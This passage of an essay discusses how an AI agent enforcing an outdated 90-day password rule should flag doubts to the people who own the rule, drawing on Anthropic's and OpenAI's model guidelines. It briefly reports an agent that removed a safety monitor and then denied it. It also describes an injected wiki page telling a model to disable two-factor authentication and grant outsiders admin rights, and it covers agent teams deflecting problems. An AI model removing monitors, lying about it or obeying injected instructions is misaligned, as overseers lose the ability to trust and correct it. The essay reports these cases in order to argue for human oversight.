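Even here, the agent should leave the setting at 90 and flag the rule, because the head of security is available and waiting two weeks does little harm. The head of security might reply that a customer insists on expiry, which the agent hadn't known. If the only reply is that expiry "adds some security", the agent should still enforce the rule. The rule wastes forty minutes of each employee's time a year, but that is far less serious than the wrongs that Gur thinks require disobedience.

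## How should an agent raise a doubt about a rule?

An agent that keeps enforcing the 90-day rule can still help change it, but only if someone with the power to act reads the agent's flag and believes it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec for its GPT models both describe how the companies want a model to act when it disagrees with an instruction.

### What two developers ask of their models

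*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because nobody can write rules for every situation and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. It keeps clear rules where mistakes would be very serious or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Businesses that deploy Claude may make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. If an instruction looks odd but could plausibly have a legitimate business reason, Claude should give it the benefit of the doubt, though less so the more harm it could do. A 90-day expiry rule easily qualifies, since many companies have a contract that requires one and the harm is small.

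Two of their programming examples fit the password case well. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a fix that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to do it the user's way. By the same reasoning, the agent at the 2,000-person company should tell the head of security about NIST's ban and leave the setting at 90.

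Askell and colleagues also worry about what a model learns from following a rule that helps nobody. They think it may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is helping, and then behave worse in other situations. If they are right, training an agent to enforce outdated rules silently could also harm its behavior in tasks unrelated to passwords.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's first, then the product developer's, then the user's. Text that a model finds with a tool, such as a web page, has no authority unless a higher instruction gives it some. The company's agent can therefore use what it reads in NIST's guidelines without having to follow them as instructions. OpenAI wants models to follow the letter and the spirit of their instructions. It compares the model to a conscientious employee who may politely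 push back but respects the user's final decision.

OpenAI is stricter about models acting alone. A model must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user, even when going further seems best for the user. If it thinks a wider scope would help, it should ask for approval. It also shouldn't make itself an enforcer of laws or morality, for instance by whistleblowing. If the company's agent thinks a customer or a standards body should hear about an outdated rule, it should suggest this to its principals and let them send the message.

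OpenAI tells models to usually ignore instructions that don't apply, including those "suspected to be mistaken". This could mislead an agent that doubts a rule, because the mistakes OpenAI describes are slips, such as a user forgetting the word "not". Even then, the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The company that set the 90-day rule meant what it wrote, so its mistake is of a different kind.

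OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar overall. He sums up the new position as warning people who are about to make a mistake but letting them make it. Models should also flag any disagreement with people's decisions, and shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. Users can now override the rule about limiting side effects, which nobody could do before, so that safeguard is weaker on paper.

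Anthropic has not replaced its January text. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), was last edited in October and still presents that text. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. For an outdated password rule, though, both approaches lead an agent to speak up and then respect the decision.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it, an incident OpenAI disclosed the week before the new edition. So if an agent flags a doubt about a rule and says it is still enforcing that rule, the company should confirm this from the system's logs.

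### A wiki page with altered security instructions

The 2025 edition of the Model Spec has an example that closely resembles a change of password policy. A user says the IT department has updated its procedures and asks the model to follow an internal wiki page. An attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary security advice with instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to point out that these steps contradict usual security practice and to ask for confirmation before changing anything.

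That is clearly right in this example, but only because the model's information about usual practice is correct. Suppose the head of security reads the 2025 NIST guidelines and posts a new policy that ends password expiry and drops the composition rules. A model trained on older advice could treat the loss of two protections at once as a sign of an attack. The three models that Prakash and colleagues tested in 2024 still recommended frequent password changes. Newer models probably don't, but the risk will return whenever advice changes after a model is trained.

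Stale knowledge can make a model greatly overestimate the chance that a policy change is an attack. In a hypothetical example, attackers have altered one policy page in 1,000. Half of the altered pages give outsiders administrator rights, and so does one genuine update in 10,000, so a page with that instruction has an 83% chance of being an attacker's work. An instruction to end password expiry is much less suspicious. If 5% of altered pages and 10% of genuine updates include it, the chance of an attack is only about one in 2,000. But a model with outdated knowledge might estimate that only one genuine update in 10,000 would include it, which would put the chance of an attack at one in three.

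Asking for confirmation is still a good response, because it takes the head of security a minute and protects the company if the page is fake. The agent does harm if it refuses to carry out a policy that the head of security has confirmed, or if it keeps changing the setting back to 90. It should look up the current standard before it describes an instruction as bad practice. It should also ask someone who is likely to know whether the change is genuine. In OpenAI's example, the model asks the user who sent the link, who may know only what the wiki page says. Messaging the page's owner directly is better, and the page's edit history may also show whether the change is genuine.

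Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new edition have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older wiki example has the same weakness. In a harder version, the page's only change would be to end password expiry.

### What a useful flag contains

A busy person should be able to check a flag quickly and answer it. For the company's password rule, it could look like this:

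| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| The rule | The 2015 password policy requires every employee to choose a new password every 90 days |
| Source and version | The policy cites NIST SP 800-63 without naming an edition. The July 2025 edition forbids scheduled changes |
| Evidence against | In a University of North Carolina study, a program that had an old password found a later one in 41% of the accounts tested |
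| Evidence for | Expiry can shut out a thief nobody has noticed, which matters most on accounts without a second factor |
| Cost | 8,000 changes a year, or about 1,333 hours if each takes ten minutes |
| Still unknown | Whether any customer's contract requires expiry |
| Who can decide | The head of security |
| Meanwhile | The agent keeps the setting at 90 days |

The source and version are the most useful part of the flag because the head of security can check them in a minute without trusting the agent. The time spent on password changes is an estimate, so the flag includes the assumption behind it. A reader who thinks a change takes five minutes instead of ten can halve the total.

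An agent should include the evidence in favour of the rule in its flag, even if that makes the flag less persuasive, because the head of security may read nothing else on the subject before deciding. For the same reason, the agent should separate the near-certain claim that the policy's citation is out of date from the less certain claim that the company should drop expiry.

Without the last row, the head of security might assume that the agent has already turned expiry off or has stopped enforcing the rule until someone replies. The flag should end with a question that has a short answer, such as whether to keep the rule, drop it or check the contracts first.

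### Using the routes that already exist

Most organisations already have ways to depart from a rule or change it, and a flag should name the one that fits. An exception suits a sound rule that one system can't meet, such as the old warehouse controller that accepts only eight characters. If the rule is wrong for everybody, as with password expiry, its owner should amend it, because granting 2,000 exceptions would abolish the rule without anyone having decided to. A compensating control works when an outside body insists on a rule's purpose but will accept another way of achieving it.

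Organisations that use NIST's catalogue of controls can adapt a standard set to their own systems through a formal process called tailoring. They can leave out controls that don't apply, fill in values that NIST leaves open or substitute compensating controls, and they record their reasons. The US defence department's 60-day limit began as one of those open values. An agent on a defence system should therefore raise its doubt with the officials who choose the value, because the technician who applies it and the inspector who checks it can't change it.

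### Four cases

If the 90-day rule is only the company's internal policy, the agent should keep enforcing it and send the flag to the head of security with a draft amendment. That one person can correct the mistake for all 2,000 employees, so the agent has no reason to act alone. If the head of security agrees, the blocklist and the checks for compromised accounts need to be working before the company turns off password expiry. Someone also has to update every automated check that tests for the 90-day setting. Otherwise another program may report the new setting as a failure or change it back.

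If the head of security decides to keep the rule, the agent should record the decision and the reason, then go on enforcing it. It should raise the matter again only when something relevant changes or the rule comes up for review.

The answer is different if the company takes card payments under a contract that requires 90-day password changes for accounts with no second factor. The contract is binding and NIST's guidelines are voluntary for the company, so the agent must keep enforcing expiry on those accounts. It can still flag that the company may be applying the rule far too widely. If only 60 of the 2,000 accounts fall under the contract, and 20 of those lack a second factor, the contract requires 80 password changes a year instead of 8,000, which would take employees about 13 hours instead of 1,333. Adding a second factor to those 20 accounts would let the company follow NIST's guidelines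 and still meet the contract.

The agent shouldn't decide for itself which accounts the contract covers. A payroll account may have access to card data without the agent knowing, and a mistake could put the company in breach. The setting should stay at 90 for everyone until the head of security and the legal department have confirmed the list of covered accounts.

The agent should keep to the schedule for replacing the long random keys that programs use to log in to databases. It should not cite NIST's ban against that schedule, because the ban covers only passwords that people choose. If it made that mistake, the head of security might trust its next flag less. If replacing a key every 30 days has caused three outages in a year, though, the agent could report the outages and ask why the company chose 30 days. It should also report any "machine" password that an administrator invented, and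 suggest that a program generate the next one.

An agent acting as auditor has to judge the company by the standard the audit names, even if it disagrees with that standard. A 90-day password expiry setting passes an audit against the company's own policy but fails one against NIST's 2025 guidelines. Readers of an audit report rely on "pass" meaning the same thing for every company, which it wouldn't if the agent quietly substituted a standard it preferred. In an audit against the company's policy, the agent should therefore record a pass and add a separate observation that the policy cites a source that now forbids the rule. If an administrator had turned expiry off without permission, the agent should record a failure and add the same observation.

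An auditor should also avoid checking its own work. The company's agent enforces the password setting and collects the evidence, so someone other than that agent or a second copy of the same model should judge whether the company complies. If an audit firm's agents keep finding the same outdated rule among its clients, they should report the pattern to the firm. People there can then decide whether to tell the standards body, which they could do without naming any clients.

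### When there are too many flags

One objection is that people will stop reading the flags. Hospitals have long had this problem, called alert fatigue, with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Ignoring them was often sensible, because some were irrelevant. But *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that doctors' acceptance of reminders also fell as the number increased, by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

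Those alerts interrupt doctors at work, whereas a head of security can read a flag about an outdated rule next week, so the problem may be smaller for flags, though it is unlikely to disappear. OpenAI similarly warns that users may get into the habit of approving everything if agents ask them to confirm trivial actions.

The risk of fatigue gives an agent reason to flag rules more selectively. A mistaken flag might waste only half an hour, but it also uses up attention that later flags need. Imagine that the company has 400 compliance rules, of which 20 are outdated. A sensitive agent flags 16 of the outdated rules but also 10% of the sound ones, for a total of 54 flags, fewer than a third of them justified. A more selective agent flags only 12 of the outdated rules and 2% of the sound ones, about 20 flags in all. If the head of security reads 20 flags a year, picked at random, they will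 learn of about six outdated rules from the sensitive agent and about 12 from the selective one.

An agent can also send fewer flags by grouping its doubts. It should raise a doubt once for each rule, not at each of 8,000 password changes, and combine reports from several agents about the same rule. Most doubts can wait for a quarterly list that starts with the rules that waste the most time or do the most harm. The agent should send a flag immediately only if waiting would do damage, for example when it is about to lock out an administrator who may be stopping a break-in.

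### When people only pretend to have doubts

Employees may learn that questioning a rule gets them out of it. Someone who hasn't done the yearly security course could tell the agent that research shows such courses are useless and ask it to record the course as complete. Since phishing training seems to help only a little, the agent can't dismiss the argument just because it suits the employee.

An agent should pass on an employee's doubt about a rule without excusing the employee from following it. For example, it can send an argument against a training rule to the rule's owner, but the employee still has to take the course in the meantime. Since pretending to have doubts doesn't get anyone out of the course, the agent doesn't need to guess employees' motives. A lazy employee can be right about a rule, and the owner can check the evidence no matter who supplied it. If 50 employees send the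 same argument, the agent should count it as one piece of evidence, though it might mention that 50 people find the rule a burden.

OpenAI gives its models some protection against this kind of pressure. A user's message can't change how a model interprets instructions from someone with more authority, even if the user offers a logical argument or claims that thousands of people will die.

More dangerously, outsiders may publish a fake notice that NIST has withdrawn a sound rule. An agent that only flags won't switch anything off in response, but its flag could make the lie more credible. The agent should find the claim on NIST's own website before repeating it, and give the exact edition so the head of security can check it too.

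### When nobody owns the rule

A flag is useless unless it reaches someone responsible for the rule. The person who wrote the 2015 password policy may have left, and the security and IT departments may each think the other owns the rule. Having several agents can add to the confusion. If one enforces the setting, another collects the evidence and a third advises on policy, each may leave the others to report the problem.

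*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied this kind of failure in teams of agents doing software and consulting work. The teams could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team.

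The study didn't cover compliance rules, but its remedies are easy to copy. The company could make one agent responsible for collecting doubts about rules and instruct the others to send theirs to it. But the system would then depend on that agent recognising good doubts, so people should occasionally check the ones it rejected.

A lead agent can't replace a human owner, because only a person with authority can change the policy. If a rule has no owner, the agent should first ask the head of security to appoint one. Each flag should have a deadline for a reply, after which it goes to the next manager up. The rule stays in force in the meantime, since silence isn't permission to drop it. An agent won't get discouraged if nobody replies, as an employee might, but its flags are just as easy to ignore. Executives could receive a regular count of unanswered flags, which would make it harder for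 everyone to assume that someone else is handling them.

### Giving rules reasons and review dates

Flags would be easier to write and to answer if every rule came with a short record. The record for a password expiry rule could list the rule's owner, the edition of the standard behind it, any contract that requires it, the reason for it and the next review date. An agent could then find in seconds what might otherwise take days to piece together from old emails.

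The reason should be specific enough for evidence to count against it, as Herley recommends for security claims in general. For example, it should be "expiry stops a person who has an old password from logging in later" rather than "expiry improves security". A stated reason also helps an agent apply the rule sensibly. If the recorded reason for changing shared passwords is that people who leave must lose access, an agent can see that the payroll server needs a new password on the day someone leaves, regardless of the schedule. Askell and colleagues try to explain their rules to Claude for much the same purpose, hoping that it will understand them well enough to have written them itself. However, an agent may decide that the reason no longer applies and stop following the rule, so the record should also state who is allowed to change the rule.

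A review date guarantees only that someone looks at the rule. The University of Florida's expiry rule, for example, stayed in place after a review in 2025. Reviewers need to check whether the cited source has changed, whether the reason still holds and how much time the rule takes.

An agent can ask the first of these questions every week. If a rule loses its support at a random moment, a yearly review will catch this six months later on average. In that time, the password rule would take up another 667 hours of employees' time. An agent that checks the source weekly and gets an answer within two weeks could reduce that to well under 100 hours. Yearly reviews would still be necessary, because new research can undermine a rule while the standard behind it stays the same.

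Some organisations might go further and let rules lapse on a set date unless the owner renews them. This would remove ownerless rules automatically, but it could also remove a good rule just because its owner was on leave. Automatic lapse suits rules that take up a lot of people's time and whose absence for a month would do little damage, such as a yearly training course. It is safer to keep a rule like disk encryption in force until someone decides to end it, because it takes employees almost no time and its lapse could expose the data on a stolen laptop.
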